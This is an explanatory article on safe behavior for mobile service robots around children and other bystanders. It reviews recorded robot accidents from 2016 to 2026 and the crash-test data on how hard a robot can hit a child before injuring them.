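# Specifying safe mobile robot behavior around children and other unpredictable bystanders

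## Robots among people who did not choose to meet them

Until recently, most mobile robots, which travel under their own control, worked in factories, warehouses and laboratories, around people who were also there to work. Companies now also run them on sidewalks and in restaurants, airports and shopping centers, around people who have no business with them and did not agree to be near them. How safe such a robot is depends a good deal on what its designers assumed about these people, and on how it responds when one of them is a three-year-old, is blind, or wants to kick it.

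### The machines and their numbers

Sidewalk delivery robots are lockers on wheels that vary widely in weight and speed. A 2017 model from Starship Technologies, one of the larger operators, weighs 25 kilograms and stands 57 centimeters high without its flag, according to the Science Museum Group's catalog entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*. It carries up to 9.1 kilograms of goods at about 6 kilometers an hour, an average walking speed. The data sheet *Postmates Serve* lists an early model from Serve Robotics at 73 kilograms, 105 centimeters and 10 kilometers an hour. New Atlas' *Serve Robotics third generation autonomous delivery robot* gives the newer version a top speed of 4.9 meters per second, nearly 18 kilometers an hour. Kinetic energy grows with mass and with the square of speed, so the early Serve robot at full speed has about eight times the energy of the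 Starship robot. A robot of the same 73 kilograms moving at 4.9 meters per second would have about 25 times the energy of the Starship robot.

Restaurant robots are mostly stacks of trays on wheels, which staff load in the kitchen and guests unload at the table. Cleaning robots scrub or sweep large floors and vary widely in size. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two of them at work in a large European airport, one hip-high and the other chest-high and big enough for a cleaner to ride. Security robots patrol parking lots and malls with cameras. Robot dogs walk on four legs, so they can climb stairs, and mostly do inspection and patrol work. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, and those that walk on two legs may fall on whoever is next to them if they lose power, whereas a wheeled robot stays where it is.

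Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Service robots do useful tasks for people or equipment rather than manufacturing. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of the total. Hospitality robots, mostly guides, information points and telepresence machines, came second, and cleaning robots came third. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household use. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. Because the sample changes each year, the federation advises strongly against comparing one year's report with another's. This caution applies to security robots, whose most recent count is from 2024. The federation's *Service Robots See Global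 Growth Boom* counted 3,100 search, rescue and security robots that year, three quarters of them for security.

Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids, meaning those taller than 140 centimeters, were sold in 2025. The tally excludes consumer and military machines, and many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI models. Humanoids also often still need a person to steer them remotely, so few of them meet the public for now, although Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026.

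None of these categories separates robots that meet the public from robots that meet only staff. A cart in a hospital basement and a cart on a sidewalk can both count as transport. Sales are also a poor measure of exposure, because a single robot on a busy street passes many people. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company has just over 3,000 robots in eight countries, making more than 125,000 road crossings a day. Each robot therefore makes around 40 crossings a day on average, at places where pedestrians also cross.

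### The basic terms

A *user* deals with the robot on purpose, such as a student who ordered the burrito it is delivering or a diner who lifts a plate off its tray. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an *operator* as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's operation. ISO's technical committees write most of the safety standards for machines. A *remote operator* watches or steers the robot from somewhere else. A *bystander* is a person near the robot who is neither its user nor its operator and has not agreed to deal with it.

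ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of the next edition, defines the operator but not the user or the bystander. It defines human–robot interaction as an exchange "to perform a task by means of a user interface", which excludes a child running circles around a delivery robot.

In a *risk assessment*, designers list the ways a machine could hurt someone and decide what to do about each. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Under the draft of the basic machinery standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2025), the designer first defines the limits of the machine (what it is for, where it moves, how long it lasts), then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and judges whether that risk needs reducing.

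When a restaurant robot carries hot soup, the soup is a hazard, and a toddler who can reach the tray is in a hazardous situation. The designer has three kinds of remedy and should try them in order. The first is to change the machine, for example by giving it a lower top speed or a higher tray. The second is safeguarding, such as a sensor that stops the robot when someone gets close. The third is information, such as a handbook, a warning sign or a beep. Information is the weakest remedy even in a factory, and it is much less effective among bystanders, who have never opened the handbook and may be too young to read the sign.

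A *protective stop* is a stop the robot makes automatically when a safety limit is crossed, for example when a person comes too near. The control program keeps its place so that the robot can resume afterward. The restart deserves as much attention as the stop, because a robot can stop in time, touch no one, and still create a hazard by moving again. In one of the airport clips, a cleaning robot halted in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child, and they all stopped too. After a few seconds the travelers began to walk around the robot, and it set off again, into the mother and child's new path. The mother had to pull the child almost into a run to get past. Brown and colleagues chose their clips from six hours of video because they showed such trouble clearly, so the clips don't show how often it happens.

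*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use the maker did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behavior, such as a child sitting on a delivery robot to get a ride. The mandate behind *Child Safety* (2009), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, applies this idea to children. It covers products that are not meant for children but are easy for them to get at, and misuse "within the normal behaviour of children". A robot on a public sidewalk fits that description closely, so its maker can't excuse itself by saying the child should have known better.

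*Operating conditions* are the places, times, speeds and surroundings for which the maker designed the robot and obtained approval. The corresponding entry in ISO's draft vocabulary gives temperature, humidity, power supply and electromagnetic fields as examples. For a robot in public, the people are usually the condition that changes fastest. At the airport, one robot was sweeping an empty gate area without trouble when a plane arrived and the passengers came through. The floor and the light stayed the same, but within moments the robot was stuck behind a luggage trolley in the crowd, and a supervisor had to drive it away by hand.

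A *behavioral specification* is a testable written statement of what the robot must do, in which situations, and under which assumptions. For example, a hypothetical specification could require a robot traveling at up to 6 kilometers an hour on a dry sidewalk in daylight to come to a stop before it touches any person at least 70 centimeters tall who approaches at up to 2 meters per second. A tester can check this with a dummy and a stopwatch. A reader can also see that it doesn't cover a crawling baby, who is lower than 70 centimeters, or a running child, who is faster than 2 meters per second.

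### What the factory could take for granted

Robot safety developed around industrial arms, which are strong and fast and, in older models, cannot detect a person. Engineers therefore kept people out by surrounding the arm with a fence. An interlock on the gate brings the arm to a safe state if someone opens the gate during work, and prevents the arm from running while the gate is open. When someone has to go inside to program the arm, it moves at no more than 250 millimeters per second. About 5 million industrial robots now work in factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), so engineers have by far the most experience with this setting. The main standard for such robots, ISO 10218, covers only industrial environments, as DIN's *Robotics* (2024) points out, and a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots.

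Newer factory robots share space with people without a fence, but those people are adults whom an employer has hired, trained and told about the robot, and can discipline for fooling around. Besides the visible fence, much of factory safety came from controlling who came near the robots.

A sidewalk has no fence, and passersby can't be trained. The area that needs protecting moves with the robot, so sensors and software must constantly do what a fence would do, in every direction from which someone might approach. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), which describes a three-day trial of a social robot in a church, notes that members of the public are unlikely to get any instruction and that catering accurately for such a diverse group is extremely difficult. There is also less supervision on a sidewalk. At the airport, cleaning staff take over when a robot gets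 too close to people, and they prefer to send the robots out at night. A delivery robot two kilometers from its depot has, at best, a remote operator with a video link.

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* makes this criticism most sharply, about the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. A revised text, now in its approval phase, will replace that edition. According to the article, the 2014 text treats public places as if they had the same hazards as homes and offices, and lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. The article names three things that public spaces add: crowds, social norms about distance and right of way, and misbehavior. The first two are partly matters of comfort. A robot that pushes into a line at a café counter, as one did at the airport, is being rude, but this becomes a safety problem when people react by moving, sometimes abruptly and backward.

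*The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten et al., 2020), a call for papers for a workshop on human–robot interaction, proposed the term "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, for people who find themselves in a robot's presence without seeking to interact with it. The workshop's organizers complained that the field had mostly studied users in laboratories. The term caught on to some extent. *Incidental Encounters with Robots* (2022) applied it to more than three hundred encounters in an outdoor public space.

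Some bystanders do choose to meet the robot. The call lists robot bullying and attempted theft among the behaviors to study, and a teenager who crosses the street to kick a robot has sought an interaction. The teenager is still a "bystander" in the sense given above, because they are neither user nor operator and have made no agreement with anyone, and the robot still must not injure them.

### The assumed user model and five ways to depart from it

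The two airport robots cleaned among travelers without colliding with anyone, partly because the travelers made room for them. In the café line, one man stepped forward and two women stepped back to open a gap for the robot. It did not use the gap, and one of the women had to move again when it went around. All three could see the robot, guess roughly what it was doing and get out of its way. A good record among such people is little evidence of what would happen to someone who could do none of these things.

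A robot's *assumed user model* is what its designers take for granted about the bodies, movement, knowledge and intentions of the people near it. Some of these assumptions may be written in the risk assessment, while others are implicit in a speed setting or camera angle. For example, Starship's cameras cover the scene only up to knee height while the robot navigates, to protect privacy, which limits what the images can reveal about who is standing there. Real bystanders differ from the model mainly in body, perception, movement, understanding and intention.

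The bystander's body comes first because it determines how much a given blow hurts. A three-year-old weighs around 14 kilograms. Even the light Starship robot is much heavier than that, and the early Serve robot is taller than the child and about five times the child's weight. Frailty also matters, because an old man with brittle bones may be of average height and weight and still break a hip in a fall that would barely hurt a student.

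Departures in perception are differences in what a person can notice. A blind woman walking with a cane may not notice a quiet electric robot until the cane touches it. Distraction is far more common and briefly has much the same effect, as when someone walking to the bus reads a phone instead of looking ahead.

Designers tend to picture people who walk upright at a steady pace and can sidestep. But a boy may run out of a shop doorway, a baby may crawl between restaurant tables, and people on wheels can't sidestep. Someone in a wheelchair who meets a robot on a narrow stretch of sidewalk can't step off the curb to let it by, and may have to reverse to the last driveway. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) mentions accessibility for people with disabilities among the concerns raised in field research on delivery robots, and San Francisco strictly limited the robots after residents complained about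 congestion and access.

Understanding a robot means knowing what it is and what it will do next. A toddler may mistake a robot with a friendly face for a pet and hug it. A man with dementia may stand in front of one and wait for it to answer him. Other people have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. The adult travelers at the airport, for example, couldn't tell whether the robot in their path was giving way or stuck.

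Finally, some people do not try to avoid a collision, although designers usually assume they will. Children who discover that a robot stops whenever they jump in front of it often keep doing it on purpose, and researchers saw children playing with the sensors of early public robots in this way. Adults also provoke robots or try to steal what is inside. Stepping in front of a robot deliberately is as physically dangerous as doing so by mistake, but deliberate behavior is harder to design for because the person adapts to whatever the robot does.

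ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for child safety in standards and other specifications* (2014) counts everyone under 14 as a child and treats body measurements, motor skills and cognitive development as separate subjects. This separation is useful because a 13-year-old may be as tall as an adult and still be the person on the street most likely to test what the robot does when someone sits on it. A two-year-old can differ from the assumed user in all five respects at once. A measure that addresses one difference can be useless or harmful for another. For example, a warning tone helps the blind woman with the cane, means nothing to the man with dementia, and may make the toddler run toward the robot.

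## What recorded accidents show

Detailed reports of mobile robots hurting bystanders go back at least to 2016. There are few of them, most of the injuries were minor, and the injured person and the company often disagree about what happened. But the reports show how designers' assumptions have failed with real people.

### The toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

On July 7, 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot patrolling a mall in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. The K5 is about 1.5 meters tall and weighs 136 kilograms, more than ten times the weight of a typical child that age. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that it "did not stop and it kept moving forward". *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reports that the robot also ran over his right foot, which swelled, and scraped his leg.

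Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in an incident report six days later. In this version, the boy left his guardians and ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backward into the front of the robot, the robot stopped, and he fell. Once the adults had picked him up and the path was clear, the robot resumed patrolling. The company apologized for what it called a "freakish accident".

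Knightscope's description of the robot's video differs slightly from its written report. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said the robot veered away and stopped before the boy looked back at his parents and ran into it. In the written report, the robot stopped when he hit it. If the robot was already stationary, all the speed in the collision came from the boy, so better brakes would not have helped him.

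Knightscope also noted that the robot's sensors gave no vibration alert and that its motors did not fault, as they would have on meeting an obstacle, presumably as evidence that the robot did not drive over the child. But even in the company's account, the child ran into the robot and fell without triggering a vibration alert. The sensors could also have missed a small foot under a wheel, so the lack of an alert does little to settle the dispute.

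If the company is right, the failed assumption was about how the child would move. Veering left is a sensible way to avoid someone who keeps running in the same direction or is watching the robot, but a toddler looking over his shoulder at his parents does neither. If the mother is right, the robot also failed to detect that it had hit someone.

The mall took its K5 robots out of service while it investigated, according to Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016). The parents said a security guard had told them that a K5 had hurt another child days earlier. Knightscope said its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles "without any reported incidents". Both statements could be true, because an injury that nobody reports to the company would not appear in its count.

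### A robot that reversed

The accident with the best evidence happened at Arizona State University on September 22, 2023, when two security cameras filmed a Starship delivery robot knocking down a parking employee. Van Buhler (2023), the campus police officer who responded, and a police analyst both watched the footage. The robot was traveling along a sidewalk past the entrance to a parking garage. The employee waited for it to pass and then crossed behind it. The robot abruptly reversed, hit her and kept reversing as she fell on her back. It then drove forward a few feet and reversed toward her again while she lay on the ground, but stopped before reaching her.

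She had lower back pain, a fresh cut about 10 centimeters long near her elbow, and trouble walking. Even a light robot like Starship's can make an adult fall, and at least some of her injuries probably came from the *secondary impact*, the blow from hitting the ground.

The employee saw the robot, let it go first and kept out of its way, just as a designer would hope. She could not know that it would change direction. It had reasonably backed up shortly before, when a vehicle tried to enter the garage, but when it hit her, Van Buhler could see no vehicle or other obstacle in front of it. The police report gives no technical cause and does not establish whether the robot was driving itself or a remote operator had taken over, as might happen at a busy garage entrance.

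Starship told the officer that the robot's own footage would take about 24 hours to obtain. A company representative asked for the employee's details so the company could offer her its insurance information and "promo codes". A pending lawsuit against Starship in Arizona alleges a very similar incident, in which a robot pushed a 73-year-old woman down and then rammed her as she tried to get up.

A stationary robot can endanger someone in a wheelchair. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user and doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, reported that a Starship robot had stopped on the curb ramp she needed while she was still crossing the street. Treating a stopped robot as safe, as engineers usually do, assumes that people can step around it. Moving robots pose a different problem. In a 2025 video from West Hollywood, a Serve robot moved across the path of a man on a mobility scooter,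 and they collided.

### Shows, remote controls and a child at the controls

A robot can move autonomously, play back a scripted performance, or be steered by a person. In autonomous motion, software chooses the movement from what the sensors detect. A scripted performance, such as a dance, is a prepared sequence that may take no account of who is standing nearby. The same injury calls for a different remedy in each case. Autonomous robots need better detection and planning, performances need a cleared area, and robots steered by a person need operator training or limits on the controls.

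It is unclear which of these applies to the most widely shared accident of 2026. In early June, a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing at a public event in Xinjiang when it spun around and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over and fell (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). The G1 weighs about 32 kilograms, and its joints can produce more than 100 newton-meters of torque, although the force of a kick does not depend on torque alone. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother said staff were "slow to react", according to a *Shanghai Daily* report cited in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026).

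The title of the Reddit post that spread the video claimed that the robot "goes rogue", which suggests autonomous behavior. According to the line under Prada's headline, engineers say the robot was functioning "as intended", which would fit a scripted kick, but the article names no engineer and gives no source. Prada also jokes that the robot's apparent embarrassment afterward was really its human handlers' embarrassment, which would mean that someone was steering it.

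A robot doesn't need a spin kick to move through a crowd, so someone had most likely prepared the kick for the show, whatever triggered it at that moment. If so, the robot may not have been checking for people, and the only protection was the distance between it and the audience. In that case, the organizers relied on small children to judge how far a humanoid's leg reaches and to stay out of range.

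Later that month, a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl in the forehead outside a robot shop in Wuhan. Her family said that another child was operating it, that she had crouched down to play with it, and that staff gave no warning. The *People's Daily* article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) also reports the shop's account. An employee did not know exactly what had happened, but said that staff usually tell children to keep their distance, do not normally let very young ones try the robot, and stand beside any child operating it. The shop plans to fence off a separate area for trying out the robots.

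Crouching brings a small child's head down to about the height of the robot's body, so a bump that would have hit a standing adult's shin hit this girl's forehead. If the family is right, the assumption that the person with the controller would look out for others also failed. The planned fence suits a shop demonstration because the robot doesn't need to leave the area.

方 also describes an older case in which the cause is better established. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot drove into a glass panel on a stand, and the falling glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organizers said that a member of the exhibitor's staff had pressed forward instead of reverse. The manufacturer denied any fault in the robot, but said that its face cover was open, which switched off the obstacle sensors, and that the staff member had not pressed stop soon enough. A factory interlock stops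 a machine when a guard is opened, whereas opening this robot's cover removed a protection and left it free to drive. A different design could have prevented the accident despite the staff member's error.

### Nine bus passengers in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a delivery robot entered a crosswalk against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. Starship operated the robot, which made deliveries for the company Bolt. A city bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The municipal transport company put the number of injured at up to nine, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Kaper's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (2026) reports that the bus still hit the robot, and that a camera on the bus filmed the bus pushing the robot across the road.

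None of the injured people had touched the robot. Their injuries came from the braking, so they would have been just as severe with a lighter robot with soft padding. A specification that only limits how hard the robot may hit a person would not have covered this accident. Designers also have to consider what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do to avoid the robot, and who might get hurt when they do.

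Starship blamed the darkness, an illuminated advertisement, and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, also said that a light sensor had malfunctioned, as reported in IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026). Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

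Aaviksoo said that "exceptional situations do occur", but parts of this one were ordinary. Tallinn is dark by 6 p.m. in late October, and illuminated advertisements are common in cities. If a robot can't reliably read a signal under these conditions, those conditions are outside its proper operating range, and it should wait or ask for help. Rare errors also add up in a large fleet. At the daily rate Starship reports, its robots make about 45 million road crossings a year, so an error that occurs once in ten million crossings would happen four or five times a year.

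The two sides also disagree about what the robot did after the collision. The transport company said it left before the police arrived, which may be an offense for a participant in a traffic accident. Starship said that telemetry, the data the robot sends back to the company, showed it had moved to a safe place beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Aaviksoo put the time at about ten minutes. Getting out of traffic is sensible after a collision, but a driver would also have to stay, check on the passengers and speak to the police. A specification for a robot that crosses roads should therefore cover how it behaves after an accident and who is responsible for it at the scene.

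A delivery robot had already collided with a bus in the city in April 2020, when it ran into the right wheel of a turning bus. Nobody was hurt. Near misses and harmless collisions like this are probably much more common than injuries, and they could warn operators of a problem before anyone is hurt.

### What the reports leave out

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as the distance robots traveled or the number of people they passed. Knightscope's statement after the Stanford accident is unusual because it gives exposure figures of 25,000 miles and 35,000 hours.

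Even if the K5 robots had truly injured no one in 35,000 hours, the real rate could still have been as high as one injury every 11,700 hours or so, which is about 16 months of a single robot running day and night. This estimate uses the statistical "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in a given amount of exposure, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about three events per that amount. The rule assumes that every hour carries the same risk, but an hour in an empty parking lot at night is much safer than an hour among families on a Saturday.

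The count of injuries is even less reliable. In the United States, companies that run automated cars must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so there is an official record when, for example, a robotaxi hits a child in Santa Monica. This requirement applies only to motor vehicles. 方 reports that Zhang Li, a law professor in China, has called for accident reporting requirements for humanoids in malls, schools and care homes. Since May 2026, Hangzhou has encouraged companies to give each robot a code and keep records of its production, sale, maintenance and scrapping, but 方's description of the provision does not mention accidents.

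Official records can also be hard to find. The Arizona State police filed their report under "Injured/Ill Person" and marked it as information only, because there was no crime. A search of police data for robot accidents could easily miss it. The department released this copy in July 2026, almost three years after the event.

Video strongly affects which accidents become known. The kick in Xinjiang drew worldwide attention because it was short, strange and on film, although the Arizona employee may well have had worse injuries. A video of a robot blocking a wheelchair for two minutes would probably draw less attention. Retelling also changes the facts. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, for Estonia's public broadcaster, reported that "several people" were injured. The transport company put the number of injured at "up to nine",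 which became nine in Kaper's article and "at least nine" in Wilkins (2026), *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

Two public databases collect such cases, but neither can supply an accident rate. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI systems and groups them by event. Its entry on the Stanford accident, *Incident 51*, has 27 reports of a single collision, so counting reports would measure press interest rather than injuries. The entry also dates the collision July 12, although its description gives July 7. The Machine Record covers incidents involving commercial physical robots, links each case to its sources and lets companies respond. Its Tallinn entry relies on four press reports, with no document from a regulator or court. Databases that depend on press reports miss accidents and details that the press doesn't cover.

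The cause of an accident is often harder to establish than the injury. A bystander can film a robot hitting a child, but the company holds the logs that would show whether the sensors missed the child or someone pressed the wrong button. Zheng Fei, another law professor whom 方 quotes, points out that injured people struggle to get this data. Court cases can reveal more facts, as with a restaurant robot that knocked down a child in Chaozhou in 2024, but few minor injuries reach court.

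The table below shows which of the five departures from the assumed user model applied to the injured or obstructed people. A dash means the reports mention no relevant difference. The intention column is almost empty, and nobody in these cases was trying to provoke a robot. This may be partly because a teenager who gets hurt while kicking a robot has little reason to report it.

| Case | Body | Perception | Movement | Understanding | Intention |
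|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K5, Stanford Shopping Center, 2016 | Toddler, less than a tenth of the robot's weight | Looking back at his parents, in the company's account | Ran, then changed direction | Too young to predict the robot | – |
| Starship robot, Pittsburgh, 2019 | – | – | Wheelchair user, could not step around it | – | – |
| Starship robot, Arizona State University, 2023 | – | – | – | Could not know that it would reverse | – |
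| Serve robot, West Hollywood, 2025 | – | – | On a mobility scooter, could not sidestep | – | – |
| G1, Xinjiang, 2026 | Small child | – | Stood within reach of the kick | Probably did not expect a kick | – |
| Robot dog, Wuhan, 2026 | Two-year-old, head near the robot's height | – | Crouched in front of it | Treated it as something to play with | Approached it on purpose, to play |
| Starship robot, Tallinn, 2026 | – | Probably could not see the robot from inside the bus | Standing in a moving bus | Had no warning of the braking | – |

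## How hard a robot can hit a child before it injures

The security robot that collided with the toddler at Stanford Shopping Center in 2016 weighed 136 kilograms. For *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), of the Swiss university EPFL, drove a machine of almost that weight into a child-sized crash test dummy. They used Qolo, a motorized mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities. It weighs 60 kilograms alone, about as much as many delivery and cleaning robots, and 133 kilograms with an adult dummy riding on it.

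### The crash tests

A rail system drove the machine at a steady speed into a dummy standing on concrete. The child dummy, which is 1.05 meters tall and weighs 15 kilograms, represents a three-year-old, and the adult dummy represents an average American man. A flat nylon plate on the front of the machine hit the child dummy 14 times, on the head, chest or lower legs. It hit the adult dummy five times, always on the lower legs, where most robots would hit an adult.

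The relevant speed in a collision is the speed at which the two bodies meet, so a robot can reach the highest test speed, about 3.1 meters per second, while driving much slower than that, as many sidewalk robots do. A child running at 1.5 meters per second toward a robot moving at 1.6 meets it at 3.1. A Starship robot traveling at its usual 6 kilometers per hour (1.7 meters per second) meets a person walking toward it at about the same speed. The newer Serve robot's top speed of 4.9 meters per second is well above the tested range even if the pedestrian is standing still.

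Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). Level 2 is a moderate injury, such as a broken shin, and level 3 or higher is a serious one. The table gives the estimated probability of a serious injury, except for the adult's shin, where it gives the probability of a moderate one or worse.

| What was hit | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg machine | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14% |
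| Child's chest, 60 kg machine | 0.4% | 1.1% | 32% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg machine | 0.5% | 1.6% | 51% |
| Adult's shin, 133 kg machine | 7.7% | 15% | 33% |
| Child's head on the ground afterward, all tests | 38–62% | 7–68% | 0.3–99% (3.0 to 3.2 m/s) |

Almost all the risk of injury to the child's head and chest from the blow itself arises somewhere between 1.5 and 3.1 meters per second. At 3.1 meters per second, the blow to the head also pulled on the neck with a force of about 1.4 kilonewtons, close to the 1.55 kilonewtons at which the reference values put the chance of a serious neck injury at 20%. The chest injury estimates are based on how far the plate pushed in the ribs, which was 23 millimeters with the lighter machine and 28 with the heavier one. These estimates are rough. When the researchers repeated the heavier test slightly faster, at 3.2 meters per second, the estimated risk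 of chest injury fell from 51% to 40%.

The adult's shin was the only place where driving slowly did not bring the risk from the blow below 5%, the limit that Paez-Granados and Billard propose for serious injury. A shin fracture is less severe than a crushed chest, and by a second measure, which counts only compression along the bone, the chance of a fracture was below 7% even at 3.1 meters per second. But a broken shin can mean a long loss of mobility for an old person, and the study estimates that people over 70 break this bone 1.7 to 1.9 times as easily. The force on the child's legs reached 2.2 kilonewtons, which can't be converted into a probability of injury because no accepted injury limits exist for a small child's shin.

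### The head injury criterion

The head injury criterion (HIC) is a number computed from the acceleration of the head during a blow:

HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time interval, in seconds. The formula raises the average acceleration over the interval to the power 2.5 and multiplies it by the interval's length. The HIC is the highest result for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds in these tests. A steady 50 g for 10 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 177, and a steady 100 g for the same time gives 1,000. Doubling the acceleration for the same duration multiplies the HIC by almost six.

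The child dummy's HIC was 10 at 1.0 meters per second, 44 at 1.5 and 549 at 3.1. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing program, sets its limit for a child at 500, which corresponds to a 5% chance of serious head injury. The 14% in the table comes from a different curve, which scales adult data down to a child. The study's supplement also gives a formula for this probability, which yields about 31% for a HIC of 549. The measured HIC is therefore much more reliable than any percentage derived from it, but all three methods put the risk at the top speed above 5%.

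A low Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score does not rule out lesser injuries. The blow at 1.5 meters per second produced 1.5 kilonewtons of force, and a side impact of 0.9 kilonewtons can break an adult's jaw. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) made the same point earlier about factory robots. Car researchers designed HIC to separate life-threatening crashes from survivable ones. In worst-case simulations, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1.0 meters per second could break most facial bones.

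In simulations based on the crash tests, Paez-Granados and Billard found that a robot moving at only 0.15 meters per second could give a young child a concussion. This is consistent with the real test at 1.0 meters per second, which produced a HIC of just 10, because the simulation uses a higher impact speed and a different measure of injury. It adds a pedestrian moving at 1.5 meters per second, so the two meet at 1.65. Its threshold for injury is a peak acceleration above 62 g, which a very short spike can exceed without raising the HIC much. The crash tests measured 30 g at 1.0 meters per second and 61.6 g at 1.5.

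A child who runs headfirst into a hard robot at 1.5 meters per second therefore reaches the concussion threshold even if the robot is standing still. The threshold is uncertain, at 62 ± 29 g.

Anyone who takes a speed limit from the study should check whether it is the robot's speed or the relative speed. The main article gives 1.41 meters per second as the relative speed at which the risk of skull fracture reaches 5%. In the supplement, 1.4 is the robot's speed and the relative speed is about 3.0. The supplement's version fits the crash tests much better.

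### Why speed matters more than weight

When a robot hits a head that is free to move, the head starts to move too. At the moment when skin, bone and bumper are squeezed most, robot and head travel at the same speed, and conservation of momentum determines what that speed is. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the algebra. The energy that goes into the squeezing is ½mv², where v is the speed at which the two meet and m is the *reduced mass*:

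m = m₁ × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms, so the reduced mass can never exceed 2.7 kilograms, however heavy the robot is. It is about 2.1 kilograms for a 10-kilogram robot, 2.4 for a 20-kilogram robot, 2.6 for a 60-kilogram robot and 2.65 for a 133-kilogram robot. Increasing the robot's mass from 20 to 133 kilograms therefore adds only 11% to the impact energy, whereas doubling its speed quadruples it. In the EPFL simulations, a 20-kilogram robot produced 94% of the peak head acceleration of a 200-kilogram one, almost exactly what the formula predicts.

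Haddadin and colleagues found the same leveling off with industrial arms of up to 2,350 kilograms. At 3.7 meters per second, the largest arm gave a mock adult head a HIC of 246. A machine about one-eighteenth as heavy, moving more slowly, gave the child dummy's head a HIC more than twice as high. The two teams used different striking surfaces, so the comparison is rough, but reassuring results for adult heads clearly don't apply to a three-year-old's.

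The robot's weight still matters in a blow to the chest, which moves more of the child's body than a blow to the head. If the whole body of a 15-kilogram child moves, the reduced mass is 9.4 kilograms for a 25-kilogram robot and 13.5 kilograms for a 133-kilogram robot.

A robot's weight matters most when the child can't move away, for example because there is a wall behind them. The child's body then absorbs all of the robot's energy, which for a 60-kilogram robot is about 23 times what a head that is free to move would absorb at the same speed. Haddadin and colleagues cite an auto workers' union report in which most robot injuries involved clamping. A heavy robot can also keep pushing after the first contact, or drive over a foot.

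A contact sensor in the bumper can help protect a child from being pinned or run over, but it hardly softens the first blow. In tests of a lightweight robot arm striking a dummy's head, the force peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and no detection and reaction scheme was fast enough to reduce the peak.

### The blow from the ground

Every collision in the EPFL tests knocked the dummy over, even at 1.0 meters per second. Hitting the concrete was usually far worse than the collision. At the slowest speed, no direct blow to the child carried more than a 0.5% chance of serious injury, but the four falls that followed carried a 38% to 62% chance.

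Of the child dummy's 14 falls, seven had a more than 50% chance of causing serious head injury, four had between 20% and 50%, two had between 5% and 20%, and one had less than 5%. One of the three recorded adult falls was above 50%. The article also says that a fall may cause serious head injuries in 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed, but no single cut-off for injury risk produces both figures. Counting child and adult falls together, 4 of 10 at the two lower speeds and 4 of 7 at the highest speed had a more than 50% chance of causing serious head injury.

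Faster collisions did not always cause worse falls. Three chest blows at the highest speeds threw the child dummy forward and produced a head injury criterion (HIC) above 6,000. But a fast blow to the legs folded the dummy onto the robot, which slowed the dummy's fall, and the risk of head injury was only 0.3%.

A dummy can't step or put out its hands to break its fall. Small children often fall on hard ground and rarely suffer serious head injuries, so the percentages probably overstate the danger of an average fall. They are a better guide to the danger for a frail adult with slow reactions, or for someone taken by surprise, like the parking employee in Arizona.

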